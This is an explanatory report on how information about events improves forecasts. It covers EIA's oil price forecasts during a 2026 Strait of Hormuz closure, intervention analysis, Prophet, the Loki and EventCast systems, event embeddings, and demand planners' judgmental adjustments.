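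A forecaster who assumed no change in the price could also have used the news without reading it, because traders had already raised the price in response. According to the main text of the March outlook, Brent had reached $104 on 9 March, although the overview gives $94. A forecast of $104 for the rest of the year would have been off by $1 in the second quarter, $8 in the third and about $4 in the fourth. Oil prices can respond immediately to news about the future, whereas French households did not reduce their electricity demand in February 2020 in anticipation of the March lockdown.

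Comparing EIA's forecasts with a no-change forecast therefore shows whether EIA's analysis added anything to what traders had already built into the price, but doesn't isolate the value of event information. The result also depends heavily on which day's price the no-change forecast repeats. Repeating the price of almost $128 from 2 April would have been $25 too high for the second quarter, and repeating the price of just under $70 from 1 July would have been about $26 too low for the third.

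News can also make a forecast worse. In June, EIA forecast $101 for the third quarter, assuming that shipments would resume that quarter but traffic would not return to normal until early 2027, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *EIA forecasts prolonged oil market tightening amid Hormuz shipping disruptions* (2026). After the memorandum of 18 June, EIA cut the forecast to $74. The actual average was $96, so the error grew from $5 to $22. Tanker traffic had increased and the price had fallen sharply, but the improvement did not last. Oil & Gas Journal's *EIA raises third-quarter Brent forecast to $85/bbl on Strait of Hormuz disruptions* describes renewed attacks on tankers after the low of 2 July. By August, EIA was assuming severe limits on traffic for the rest of that month, according to S&P Global's *US EIA raises Brent outlook to $87/b on Hormuz shipping constraints* (2026).

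### Duration, lost supply and falling demand

An oil price forecast during a war depends on at least three estimates: how long the disruption will last, how much production it will stop, and how much less oil people will use. Errors in these estimates can offset one another.

In April, EIA forecast that Gulf producers other than Iran would lose an average of about 6.9 million barrels a day (b/d) of production in the second quarter. In July, it estimated that they had lost about 9.4 million b/d. The larger loss should have made the oil price higher than forecast, but it was $12 lower.

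Falling demand seems to explain much of the difference. Before the war, EIA expected world oil use to grow by 1.2 million b/d in 2026. It cut its growth forecast to 0.6 million in April and 0.2 million in May, and in June EIA (2026) forecast a fall of 1.1 million. By November, it expected a fall of 2.0 million. Importers, especially in Asia, used less oil because of high prices, fuel shortages and government measures to save fuel. EIA acknowledged in July that trade had shifted to other routes and demand had fallen faster than it had expected. Gulf producers sent some oil around the strait, exporters elsewhere sold more, and governments released emergency stocks.

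The errors offset each other almost exactly in the forecast of oil stocks. In April, EIA forecast that world stocks would fall by 5.1 million b/d in the second quarter, and in July it estimated that they had fallen by that much. The price forecast was still $12 too high, so a correct estimate of the total shortage was not enough to forecast the price.

The third quarter is an even clearer example. In July, EIA forecast lost output of 5.4 million b/d, close to the average of about 5.2 million in its later monthly estimates. It expected stocks to fall by 2.2 million b/d, but its November estimate put the fall at only 1.2 million. Supplies were somewhat less tight than forecast, yet the price was $22 higher. EIA attributed September's price rise to attacks on tankers and oil facilities, above all the Saudi pipeline, which had been carrying more than 5 million b/d. Buyers rushed to secure oil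 for immediate delivery. A quarterly average of lost output does not show how a sudden loss on one route, or fear of another loss, affects prices.

The length of the closure was a bigger source of error at longer horizons. In April, EIA expected lost output to fall to 2.2 million b/d in the third quarter and 0.2 million in the fourth. The third-quarter loss was more than twice the forecast, and the October loss was still 2.5 million b/d, even after a large recovery. In each outlook from March to June, EIA assumed that the strait would begin to reopen within weeks or a few months, and each time until June the closure lasted longer than assumed.

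Oil & Gas Journal's *EIA sees Brent near $90/bbl in second-half 2026 amid Middle East disruptions* (2026) reported that EIA's September forecast for Brent in the second half of the year was $8 a barrel higher than its August forecast. A month later, after the pipeline attacks, EIA raised its fourth-quarter forecast by another $14.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which represents mostly wealthy oil-importing countries, had similar difficulties. In August it forecast that the market would return to surplus towards the end of 2026. In September it expected stocks to keep falling through the fourth quarter and raised its estimate of the average deficit for the year from 1.3 to 1.7 million b/d. Econbrowser's *Prospects for Oil Prices* (2026), quoting Bloomberg's account of the change, notes that the IEA thought the war was reducing the flow of oil even more than it was reducing consumption.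 The September revision, made in response to bad news, may prove less accurate than the August forecast, because EIA estimated in November that stocks would start rising in the fourth quarter.

### Predictions of $200 oil

Early in the war, some people predicted oil would rise to $200 a barrel. Brooks (2026) points out in *Lessons from 2026* that it came nowhere near that level in either of the year's two surges (March–April and September–October). The highest daily spot price EIA reported was $138.

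Brooks does not name the forecasters or give their wording, and the wording affects how to judge them. A forecast that oil *will* reach $200 was wrong, but one that it *could* reach $200 may have been reasonable, depending on the probability the forecaster assigned.

Option prices roughly indicate that probability. An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell at a set price, and it costs more when traders expect larger price movements. Analysts can use its price to calculate implied volatility, the expected size of price movements over a year. EIA reported that implied volatility averaged 78% from the start of the war to early May and peaked at 106% on 12 March. Before the war it had generally been below 30%.

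Over a fraction t of a year, a volatility of σ gives the logarithm of the price a standard deviation of σ√t, which for three months at 78% is 0.78 × √0.25 = 0.39. If the expected price stays at $104 and the logarithm follows a normal distribution, the price in three months has about a two-thirds chance of being between $65 and $142. It has about a 3% chance of being above $200, or 7% at the peak volatility. The chance of reaching $200 at some point during the three months is roughly twice as high. Option prices also include a premium for risk, and large upward jumps may be more likely than a normal distribution allows. Even so, the calculation suggests that $200 was worth preparing for but was a poor central forecast.

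### Scoring a forecast with several scenarios

When the main uncertainty is how long an event will last, a single price forecast does not show it. A scenario forecast gives the price expected under each of several conditions, such as an early reopening of the strait or a long closure, which helps a company plan for each. Scenario forecasts are harder to evaluate, because only one of the conditions occurs and nobody observes the prices that would have followed from the others.

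If the forecaster gives each scenario a probability, an evaluator can combine them into one distribution and score it as usual:

F(z) = p₁F₁(z) + p₂F₂(z) + …

where p₁ is the probability of the first scenario and F₁ is the distribution of prices if it occurs. Suppose that a forecaster gives a 60% chance to an early reopening with oil at $75 and a 40% chance to a long closure with oil at $110. The CRPS, the score for probability forecasts introduced earlier, is 5.6 if the price turns out to be $75 and 12.6 if it is $110. A forecaster who names only the likelier price scores 0 or 35. If the probabilities are right, the average scores are 8.4 for the two scenarios and 14 for the single price, and a lower score is better. A single event can't show whether 60% was the right probability. That takes many forecasts, with early reopenings in about 60% of the cases that received that probability.

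If a forecast gives scenarios without probabilities, an evaluator can score only the scenario whose condition occurred. The evaluator should identify that scenario before looking at the price, because otherwise the forecaster can claim credit for whichever scenario came closest.

EIA's May outlook allows a rough test of this kind. The main forecast assumed that the strait would reopen in late May and that Brent would be around $106 in May and June. EIA also calculated that a delay until late June would raise prices by more than $20 in the near term, which implies a price above $126. The delay scenario was closer to what happened, since the two countries signed their memorandum on 18 June and traffic increased afterwards. Yet Brent averaged $85 in June, over $40 below the scenario price. Traders may have lowered the price partly because they expected the agreement, and EIA did not specify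 which months it meant by the near term. Still, a better guess about the reopening date would have made EIA's June forecast worse, because its model appears to have overestimated the effect of a longer closure.

The European Central Bank (ECB) greatly underestimated inflation in its forecasts for 2021 and 2022. When ECB staff project inflation, they use energy prices from futures markets as an assumption instead of forecasting those prices themselves. In *What explains recent errors in the inflation projections of Eurosystem and ECB staff?* (2022), they attributed much of the error to the assumed energy prices, which had turned out far too low.

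Forecasters make such a breakdown by putting the actual energy prices into the forecasting model and seeing how much of the error disappears. Suppose a bank forecast inflation of 2%, the outcome was 6%, and the model gives 5% with the actual energy prices. Three of the four percentage points of error then come from the energy assumption and one from everything else. The accuracy of this split depends on the model. For example, if the model understates how strongly energy costs affect other prices, some of the error caused by energy will be attributed to everything else.

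## Online retail and ride-hailing: promotions and holidays known in advance

A retailer preparing for Christmas knows much more than EIA knew about the war in Iran. The date and length of the event are certain, and sales records from earlier Christmases show roughly how large its effect will be. Since the 1970s, statisticians have had a method for estimating such effects and projecting them forward. Recent systems differ mainly in how they describe the event and how they separate its effect from the rest of the series.

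### Intervention analysis

Box and Tiao (1975), in *Intervention Analysis with Applications to Economic and Environmental Problems*, set out the classic model and applied it to smog in Los Angeles and to consumer prices. It splits the series into two parts:

y_t = z_t + N_t

N_t is the series as it would have been without the event, with its usual persistence and noise, and z_t is the event's effect. The forecaster describes the event with an input x_t. For a lasting change the input is a step, which is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. For a brief event it is a pulse, which is 1 in a single period and 0 in all others. A simple form of the model lets the effect build up or fade gradually:

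z_t = δz_{t−1} + ωx_t

Here ω is the immediate effect, and δ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the effect that carries over to the next period.

Suppose a one-day advertising campaign adds 20 sales on the first day, so ω is 20, and δ is 0.5. The campaign adds 10 sales on the second day, 5 on the third and 2.5 on the fourth. If the shop instead introduces free delivery permanently, with the same ω and δ, the input is a step. Sales are 20 higher on the first day, 30 on the second and 35 on the third, and the increase approaches ω/(1 − δ), or 40.

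Hays, in *Time Series Analysis*, gives a simpler version, which adds an event column I_t directly to an autoregression:

y_t = a₀ + a₁y_{t−1} + c₀I_t + noise

In this version, the event's effect fades at the rate a₁, like any other disturbance. With a separate δ, a promotion's effect can disappear overnight even in a series whose ordinary fluctuations last for weeks.

The same equations can measure the effect of a past event or forecast the effect of a future one. *Intervention Analysis Models and Outlier Detection*, a textbook chapter, applies them to strikes, policy changes and advertising promotions. To forecast, the user also has to supply the input's future values, which is easy for a promotion that is already scheduled. In a worked example with the Los Angeles ozone data, SAS, a maker of statistical software, does this by adding rows to the end of the dataset.

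Prophet, a widely used forecasting tool from Facebook, applies the idea to holidays. In its standard form it adds up separate components:

y_t = trend + seasonal pattern + Σ κ_j h_{j,t} + noise

The column h_{j,t} is 1 on the dates of holiday j and 0 otherwise. All instances of a holiday share one effect, κ_j, so Prophet estimates the Christmas effect from past Christmases and adds it to the forecast for the next one. Users can give the days before and after a holiday their own effects.

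This approach has two weaknesses in retail. Prophet fits each series separately, so if a shop has three years of records, it estimates the effect of Christmas from only three examples. The standard holiday effect is also a fixed amount. If Christmas added 50 sales when the shop sold 100 a day, Prophet will tend to add about 50 when the shop sells 200 a day.

### Loki: removing an event's effect and restoring it

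DiDi, a Chinese ride-hailing company, developed a method that deals with both problems. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Lift Out, Kick In*, describe this method, called Loki. It treats an event's effect as a proportion of the series and learns it from many shops or city areas together. The basic equation is

y_t = y⁰_t × exp(S_t)

where y⁰_t is the value without events and S_t is the event response. A response of 0 changes nothing, a positive one raises the value and a negative one lowers it. Loki makes a forecast in three steps:

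1. It divides the estimated effect out of each past value: x⁰_t = x_t × exp(−S_t).
2. An ordinary forecasting model, the backbone, extrapolates the adjusted history to give ŷ⁰_t.
3. Loki multiplies the effects of scheduled events back in: ŷ_t = ŷ⁰_t × exp(S_t).

Suppose a shop would have sold 100 units last Thursday, but a promotion with a response of 0.4 raised sales to 149, because exp(0.4) is about 1.49. Loki first divides 149 by 1.49 to recover 100. If there is no promotion next Thursday, a backbone that repeats last week's value then forecasts 100 instead of 149. If the promotion is repeated, Loki multiplies 100 by 1.49 and forecasts 149. Without the division, the forecast would count the promotion twice and come to 222. When events overlap, Loki adds their responses. A promotion with a response of 0.4 on a holiday with a response of −0.3 has a total response of 0.1, which raises sales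 from 100 to about 111.

A single event response function calculates S_t for both past and future dates. For each type of event, it combines an immediate effect with several tails that fade at different speeds. Some tails follow the event and have the same shape as the fading effect in intervention analysis. Others run backwards in time, so demand can change before the event begins. The response can also depend on how far the event has progressed, so the first day of a holiday can differ from the last. Its strength can vary by shop or area.

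Loki is trained without data on how many sales each event caused. It adjusts the response function and the backbone together to reduce the forecast error. Because Loki uses the same function to remove an event's effect from the history and add it to the forecast, an error in the estimated effect can cancel out when the event occurs in both periods. For example, if Loki puts a promotion's response at 0.6 instead of 0.4, it reduces last week's 149 to 82, then multiplies 82 by 1.82 and still forecasts 149. The error changes the forecast only when the promotion occurs in just one of the two periods, so those cases provide most of the information about the true size of its effect.

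### Results on five datasets

Zhu and colleagues compared Loki with 18 other methods. Five used only past values, three also used past events, and ten had the future events as well. The table gives the MAE divided by the standard deviation of the training data.

| Dataset and forecast period | Best history-only method | Best rival with future events | Loki |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiDi ride-hailing, 7 days | 0.162 | 0.163 | 0.157 |
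| Beijing taxis (TaxiBJ), 1 day | 0.126 | 0.119 | 0.113 |
| Walmart sales (M5), 28 days | 0.102 | 0.103 | 0.096 |
| Rossmann drugstores, 28 days | 0.248 | 0.155 | 0.137 |
| Seoul bike rentals, 1 day | 0.505 | 0.331 | 0.324 |

Information about future events greatly reduced the error for Rossmann, a German drugstore chain. Even Prophet, with an error of 0.192, did better there than every history-only method, though on the other four datasets it did worse than the best history-only method. On the ride-hailing and Walmart data, the best competing method that used information about future events was no more accurate than the best method that didn't.

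One likely reason for the Walmart result is that the sales history already contained much of the event information. The events include days linked to SNAP, the American food-assistance programme. These days recur every month, and each method received the previous 364 days of sales as input.

The columns also differ in inputs other than event information. The methods with future inputs received data on when Rossmann's shops would be open, and about 17% of the observations in that dataset are zero. For Seoul, the future inputs included the weather and whether the rental service was running. To isolate the effect of events, Zhu and colleagues ran Loki's backbone with these other inputs but without the event response function.

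| Dataset | Backbone without events | Loki | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiDi ride-hailing | 0.164 | 0.157 | 4% |
| Beijing taxis | 0.123 | 0.113 | 8% |
| Walmart sales | 0.104 | 0.096 | 7% |
| Rossmann drugstores | 0.187 | 0.137 | 27% |
| Seoul bike rentals | 0.335 | 0.324 | 3% |

For Rossmann, more than half of the improvement from 0.248 to 0.137 therefore came from the backbone and the opening days. Promotions and holidays accounted for the rest, which was the largest gain from events on any of the datasets. In Seoul, nearly all of the improvement over history-only methods came from the weather, the operating status and the backbone, and holidays added little.

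How the event information entered the model also mattered. When Zhu and colleagues fed the same Rossmann events straight into the backbone, the error fell only from 0.187 to 0.182. Multiplying in the effects of future events without cleaning the history reduced it to 0.148, and cleaning the history as well reduced it to 0.137. On the Beijing taxi data, multiplying in future effects without cleaning the history raised the error from 0.123 to 0.180, possibly because of the double counting in the example above.

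The number of events behind these results varies greatly. The Beijing test period contains one holiday and the Seoul period contains three. The Walmart test uses 70 series but only one forecast origin, so all its results come from the same four weeks. Loki's lead over its best rival was statistically significant in the Diebold-Mariano test for ride-hailing and Rossmann, but not for Beijing or Seoul. The test could not be applied to Walmart because there was only one origin.

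Zhu and colleagues also tested whether Loki estimates event effects correctly, by adding artificial events of known size to the ride-hailing and Walmart data. When the effects were proportional to demand, Loki's estimates removed at least 93% of the error that comes from ignoring them. When the events added fixed amounts instead, Loki's error on the ride-hailing data was 0.100, compared with 0.025 for a version that adds and subtracts effects. As with Castle and colleagues' lockdown indicators, information about an event helps less if the model uses the wrong form for its effect.

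### Why the gain for ride-hailing was small

The ride-hailing result is surprising because the method comes from a ride-hailing company and the data include holidays, weather and major events. *RideBench* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes these data, which DiDi synthesized from four years of half-hourly records in 200 areas. Bad weather increases demand. Demand starts to change before a holiday, varies during it and rebounds when travellers return, and it may be lower than usual on days further away. Holidays raise demand in most areas, though by very different amounts, and lower it in some.

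A column of zeros and ones describes such an event poorly. For privacy, DiDi also replaced the descriptions of concerts, sports matches and other large events with two broad categories, one for events that mainly change daytime travel and one for events that may also affect the evening. Lin and colleagues tested more than 30 methods and found that future information clearly improved week-ahead forecasts, but that existing models still did not capture well how events change the pattern of demand.

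The average over all weeks understates the benefit when there are events. Loki reduced its backbone's error by 1.8% when neither the past four weeks nor the forecast week contained an event, and by 6.3% when both did. The 6.3% may overstate the gain in practice, because this dataset counts weather as an event and the methods received the actual weather for the coming week instead of a forecast.

*Machine Learning and Time-Series Foundation Models for Day-Ahead Electricity Forecasting* (2026) gives a starker example, from a university building. Adding calendar, weather and past-consumption covariates lowered the overall MAE of the foundation model TimesFM 3.0 by only 0.04 kWh, but lowered its holiday MAE by 28%, from 34.40 to 24.76 kWh. The RMSE rose slightly on workdays and weekends, so the covariates are useful mainly where holiday accuracy matters.

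### Errors in the event calendar

Zhu and colleagues tested how much Loki depends on an accurate calendar by altering the event schedules without retraining the model. Deleting a tenth of the Rossmann events raised the error by 22%, and deleting half raised it by 78%, to about the level of the best history-only method. Moving promotions by up to two days and public holidays by one day doubled the error, to about 0.28, which is worse than using no event information. Wrong dates did more damage than missing events because they make the model remove an effect from days that had none and then add one to the wrong days in the forecast. On the ride-hailing data, the same kind of test raised the error by only 1 to 3%.

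Researchers also disagree about what a forecaster would have known in advance. *Chronos-2* (2025), the paper on the foundation model of that name, lists five covariates in the daily Rossmann data as known in advance. *Hopformer* (2026) treats Rossmann's promotions and shop openings as known only afterwards, and leaves out holiday schedules whose publication date nobody has verified. The stricter rule probably withholds some promotions that managers had planned weeks ahead, while the looser one risks leakage because a record of actual openings would also reveal unexpected closures.

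### EventCast: turning campaign records into inputs

Loki needs events already arranged in columns, but many companies record them in hurried notes full of abbreviations and spelling mistakes. A note might give "30off150" for a voucher worth 30 dollars on an order of 150, or shorten free shipping to "FS". *EventCast* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from ByteDance, the Chinese internet company, that uses a language model to read such notes.

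For each date to be forecast, the system gives the language model the country's campaign calendar, holidays and discount rules, along with the campaign notes for that day. It also supplies a fixed list of questions, such as which day of a holiday it is, whether the holiday is national or regional, how intense the sales campaign is, and whether demand is likely to rise or fall. The language model works through the questions and writes a short summary. One summary lists the first day of a regional holiday, a campaign at level 12, a one-dollar minimum order for a shipping coupon, subsidies for sellers and an expected surge in demand.

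A much smaller forecasting model takes this summary as input. It converts each piece of text into a list of numbers, which start out random and are adjusted by training on past sales. It adds these to a similar representation of the last 14 days of data, then averages a trend forecast and an event forecast using fixed weights.

The language model therefore writes mostly labels and never forecasts a sales figure. The small model has to learn each label's effect from earlier instances, much as Prophet learns the effect of a holiday. The question about expected demand is an exception, because the answer contains the language model's own judgement. That judgement could help with a new type of promotion, although event values never seen before are a harder problem, which a later section covers.

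### The EventCast trial

ByteDance has used EventCast to forecast demand on a large shopping platform since March 2025, for tasks such as planning warehouse staff. Hu and colleagues describe a 10-month trial in 160 regions of four countries, although the data they report cover January to August 2025. Promotional campaigns raised demand by an average of 85 to 120% at their peak, while public holidays lowered it by 30 to 50%. The system made forecasts one to four days ahead, because the company settles the details of many promotions only shortly before they start.

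In event periods, EventCast had an average MAE of 0.619 on a normalized scale, 67% lower than the 1.859 of TimesNet, the best of nine history-only models. That gap reflects the value of the event data as well as any advantage of EventCast's design. A fairer comparison is with models that received the same event summaries. The best of these was ChronosX, a pretrained forecaster that accepts covariates, for which the researchers split the summaries into separate event columns. Its MAE was 1.123, and EventCast's was 45% lower.

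The averages by horizon show where event data helped most. The TimesNet figures below are averages of the four countries' results.

| Days ahead | TimesNet, no events | ChronosX, no events | ChronosX with events | EventCast, no events | EventCast with events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 1.12 | 0.86 | 1.55 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.37 | 2.06 | 1.06 | 1.97 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 2.15 | 3.01 | 1.25 | 2.78 | 0.58 |
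| 4 | 3.14 | 3.85 | 1.32 | 3.63 | 0.62 |

One day ahead, EventCast's error was only 13% lower than TimesNet's, and in two of the four countries at least one history-only model was more accurate than EventCast. Four days ahead, EventCast's error was 80% lower than TimesNet's. A one-day-ahead forecast for the second day of a sale can use the first day's orders, but a four-day-ahead forecast has to be made before the sale has any effect on the data. The event schedule makes up for the missing orders, so EventCast's error hardly changed with the horizon.

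ChronosX gives the clearest measure of how much the event data helped, because it forecast reasonably well both with and without them. The data cut its error by 24% one day ahead and by 66% four days ahead. EventCast's error fell more, by 57% to 83%, but its version without events was a weak starting point, with twice TimesNet's error one day ahead. The paper's abstract reports an improvement of up to 86.9%, which does not match the paper's table of results.

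Even the comparison with equal event data has limits. Hu and colleagues added the summaries to the sales history as extra input channels for several rivals, which made some of them less accurate. PatchTST's average error in event periods rose from 2.70 without the summaries to 6.88 with them. A better way of adding the information might have narrowed EventCast's lead. The researchers also did not test their own forecaster with ordinary event columns in place of the language model's summaries, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the language model and how much from having a good event calendar.

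The history-only models were also at a disadvantage because their input covered only 14 days, which left out last month's payday sale and last year's Ramadan. A longer input would have let them pick up some of the recurring events without event information.

EventCast's MAE was 0.504 lower than that of ChronosX with event data in event periods, but only 0.063 lower over the whole test (0.885 against 0.948). If event periods made up more than about an eighth of the test, as seems likely, ChronosX was more accurate on ordinary days. A company could in principle use a different model for each kind of day, since it knows the event schedule in advance.

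### Describing events by their effects

*Impact-Driven Event Covariates for Time-Series Foundation Models*, by Alipour, Zhang and colleagues at Amazon (2026), presents another way to describe an event, based on what happened to the data in earlier years. The aim was to spot suspicious activity in daily financial transactions without raising an alarm every Black Friday. A single column of zeros and ones marks Black Friday and a quiet bank holiday in the same way. It also cannot show that sales may rise on the day while the cash arrives a week later.

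The team first estimated each account's ordinary level b_t from days away from events, and calculated the scaled difference

r_t = (y_t − b_t)/s

where s is the account's usual variability. They collected these differences from 14 days before each event to 30 days after its start, and summarized them by type of account. A neural network then compressed the summary into 16 numbers, called an event embedding. The team trained it to give similar numbers to the same event in different years and different numbers to different events. For a coming event, they averaged the embeddings from previous years and supplied the result to Chronos-2 as known-future covariates.

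They tested three ways of placing the embedding in time. One attached it only to the day of the event, another repeated it over periods before and after, and the third used separate embeddings for successive phases. The table gives the WMAPE and the interval score, which improves as forecast ranges narrow but worsens when the outcome falls outside them.

| Event information given to Chronos-2 | WMAPE | Interval score |
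|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | 201,860 |
| One column of zeros and ones | 23.3% | 163,863 |
| Embedding on the event day | 23.1% | 145,645 |
| Embedding repeated over the surrounding days | 22.7% | 151,747 |
| Separate embedding for each phase | 23.3% | 134,156 |

The simple column provided about nine-tenths of the best improvement in WMAPE but a little over half of the best improvement in the forecast ranges, where the embeddings helped more. The ranges matter because the system raises an alarm when a transaction total falls outside them.

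The best timing for the event information depended on the account. The team scored the alarms by F1, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of anomalies found and has a maximum of 1. For cash accounts, where payments arrive late, the score was 0.28 without event information, 0.34 with the simple column and 0.61 with the embedding repeated over the surrounding days. Placing the embedding only on the event day lowered the score to 0.24. For revenue accounts, which react immediately, the event-day version was best, at 0.53. Accounts dominated by month-end bookkeeping did best without any event information.

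Embeddings can also help accounts with little history. The team tested embeddings learned from other accounts on 1,000 new accounts with 13 months of data. The WMAPE was 32.3% without event information, 26.0% with the simple column and 24.6% with the event-day embedding. Prophet, which has to learn each holiday's effect from a single account, gained less from event information. In a longer paper on the system, *Impact-Driven Event Embeddings for Context-Aware Forecasting and Anomaly Detection*, adding an event column lowered Prophet's WMAPE on the original accounts only from 40.0% to 37.8%.

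All of these figures come from artificial data modelled on real transactions. The team reported similar improvements in internal tests, but company rules kept them from publishing the numbers. Their simulator gives each type of account its own response to an event, the kind of pattern the embeddings are designed to capture. It also supplies a clean event calendar, and Loki's results for Rossmann show how much a wrong date can harm a forecast. The team did not test a separate column for each named event, which is how Prophet handles holidays. Such columns would also let Chronos-2 distinguish Black Friday from a bank holiday, so some of the embeddings' small lead in WMAPE may come from identifying the event rather than describing its effect.

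## Planners who adjust statistical forecasts by hand

In most companies that make or sell physical goods, a person adds information about events to the forecast. Software first extrapolates each product's past sales, usually with a form of exponential smoothing. A demand planner then changes some of the numbers to account for a promotion, a lost customer or a shortage, often in a meeting with colleagues from sales, marketing and production. Researchers call such a change a judgmental adjustment. It doesn't require an event calendar or earlier examples, because a planner can guess the effect of something that has never happened before.

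### Four companies

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, studied more than 60,000 forecasts from a drug company, a food manufacturer, a maker of cleaning products and a large retailer. The detailed figures below come from the team's working paper on these companies, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006). For each product and period, the team collected the software's forecast s, the planner's final forecast f and actual sales y. They measured the effect of an adjustment as the change in percentage error:

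100 × (|y − f| − |y − s|) / y

A negative value means the planner improved the forecast. This happens when the planner moves the forecast in the right direction by less than twice the necessary amount. If the software forecasts 100 and sales are 120, any final forecast between 100 and 140 is an improvement.

Planners changed 61 to 92% of the manufacturers' monthly forecasts but only 8 to 14% of the retailer's weekly ones, so the evidence on adjustments comes from about 12,900 cases. The table leaves out the most extreme errors.

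| Adjustment | Cases | Mean error, software | Mean error, planner | Median error, software | Median error, planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 4,013 | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 3,392 | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer, raised | 3,049 | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, lowered | 2,409 | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

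The manufacturers' planners improved accuracy on every measure when they lowered a forecast. When they raised one, the median error fell but the mean error rose, because a minority of the increases made forecasts much less accurate.

Percentage errors exaggerate this contrast because they weigh a miss more heavily when sales are low. A correct cut therefore reduces the percentage error more than a correct increase of the same size. But the choice of measure cannot explain why planners also got the direction wrong more often when they raised forecasts. The next table shows the share of adjustments in the right direction. "Small" and "large" mean below and above the median size.

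| Adjustment | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 55% | 74% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 63% | 79% |
| Retailer, raised | 36% | 61% |
| Retailer, lowered | 77% | 82% |

Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, suggest that large changes did better than small ones because planners dare to make them only when they have good information. Many small changes served mainly to show that the planner was doing the job.

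The retailer's increases look very inaccurate partly because its planners often entered the amount of stock needed to cover all but the highest demand, rather than the sales they expected, and called it a forecast. That number looks far too high when compared with average demand.

### Optimism and reaction to noise

When the manufacturers' planners raised the software's forecasts, the median error went from about 10% too low to about 9% too high. The planners were right that sales would be higher, but their increases were roughly twice as large as necessary. When they lowered forecasts, the median error went from 14% too high to 2% too low.

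Fildes and Goodwin attribute the difference to optimism, encouraged by sales and marketing staff's enthusiasm for their own campaigns. They also checked whether planners had predicted the right effect but expected it too early, and found no evidence of this. In the working paper's figures for the manufacturers, when an adjustment was in the wrong direction, the next one was also in the wrong direction a third of the time.

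Planners also react to noise. They studied the latest sales movements closely and could offer an explanation for almost any of them, including random ones. Earlier laboratory experiments had found that people adjust forecasts even without extra information, and keep doing so when they can see on screen that it is costing them money. A study published in 2026, summarized in Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, found that managers make larger adjustments after poor performance when they believe the forecast came from AI.

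However, adjustments in the same direction as the latest change in sales lowered the median error by 6 percentage points after a rise and 12 after a fall. The team guesses that the event behind the adjustment had already begun to affect sales. If so, a method that adapted faster might have made part of the same correction without information about the event. The companies' software was a weak benchmark for this. Nobody had tuned it properly, and at the retailer, using last week's sales as the forecast was more accurate than either the software or the planners.

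The study therefore measures the value of planners' adjustments, not the value of event information. Planners at three of the companies named promotions as their main reason for adjusting, but none of the companies kept usable records of why a planner had changed a particular forecast.

### Counting the same event twice

A planner who knows the effect of a promotion can still add too much, because the software's forecast may already include part of that effect. For the shop that sells 100 units normally and 300 during a promotion, with a smoothing fraction of 0.3, a promotion in the latest period raises the software's next forecast from 100 to 160. If the shop repeats the promotion and the planner adds the usual 200, the forecast is 360, which is 60 too high. If half of all periods have promotions, the software's forecasts will average about 200, and the planner's forecasts for promotions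 about 400.

One solution is to remove past promotions from the data before forecasting, as Loki does. Another is to measure how far sales exceeded the software's own forecast in earlier promotions and add that amount instead of the full 200. The second method works if promotions are about as frequent as before.

Double counting can also occur when two departments report the same promotion and the planner allows for it twice. The working paper warns of this because the companies did not list or quantify their sources of information separately, but does not measure how often it happened. When the retailer's planners raised the software's forecasts, the median increase was 33%, although those forecasts had a median error of zero. This pattern could reflect some form of double counting, but it would also appear if the planners were setting stock levels.

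### Experiments with promotion information

In a laboratory, researchers can control what the planner knows. Fildes, Goodwin and Önkal (2015), in *Information use in supply chain forecasting*, asked participants to adjust baseline forecasts for retail products before a promotion, using sales data and written information. Participants responded to the amount of information they received, though each extra item had less effect, and the size and timing of the last promotion strongly influenced them. *Use and misuse of information in supply chain forecasting of promotion effects* (2019), a later version of the paper, relates this to research on how people neglect averages. Much of what departments tell a planner has no known predictive value, and it may distract the planner from the average effect of past promotions, which is the best guide available.

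In *Use of contextual and model-based information in adjusting promotional forecasts*, Sroginis, Fildes and Kourentzes (2023) gave participants a mix of useful and useless written information to see whether they could tell which was useful. Participants relied mainly on the last promotion's effect and the current statistical forecast, and neglected information about earlier promotions.

Relying on the last promotion alone makes forecasts less accurate than averaging several, even if nothing about promotions has changed. If promotions' effects vary independently around a fixed average with variance V, using the last effect as the forecast gives an average squared error of 2V, compared with 1.2V for the average of the last five. The typical error is therefore about 29% larger with the last effect alone.

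Participants in the 2015 experiment consistently underestimated the effects of promotions, which conflicts with the optimism seen in the data from the four companies. The participants had no sales department to please and no campaigns of their own. This suggests that the companies' optimism came at least partly from the organization, so training planners about their own biases may not be enough to remove it.

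### Tested remedies

The 2006 working paper tried several corrections on roughly the last fifth of each company's data. The table gives the mean percentage error.

| Method | Manufacturers, raised | Manufacturers, lowered | Retailer, raised | Retailer, lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 32.3% | 52.6% | 30.3% | 35.2% |
| Planner | 42.5% | 29.8% | 47.7% | 23.6% |
| Ignore the smaller half of changes | 45.1% | 36.0% | 47.3% | 27.0% |
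| Halve every change | 38.1% | 49.3% | 38.5% | 27.8% |
| Reweight by regression | 32.9% | 28.6% | 27.4% | 18.9% |

Ignoring planners' small changes to forecasts did not improve accuracy, apart from a trivial gain on the retailer's increases. Many small cuts were in the right direction, and large increases harmed accuracy most. The main reason to drop small changes is that they take up planners' time.

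Halving every adjustment reduced the harm from upward adjustments but also weakened the downward ones, which were already about right or too small. The 49.3% error for halving is suspicious, though, because if all the methods were scored on the same forecasts, it could not exceed 41.2%, the midpoint between the software's error and the planner's.

The regression learns from past data how much weight to give the software's forecast and the planner's change:

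sales = a × software forecast + b × planner's change + error

The team estimated this correction separately for each company, and separately for increases and cuts. With a at 1 and b at 0.4, for example, it changes a planner's increase from 600 to 800 into an increase from 600 to 680. It was the best of the three corrections in every column. But for the manufacturers' increases, it only brought the mean error back to about that of the software alone, so by this measure the planners' information had added nothing.

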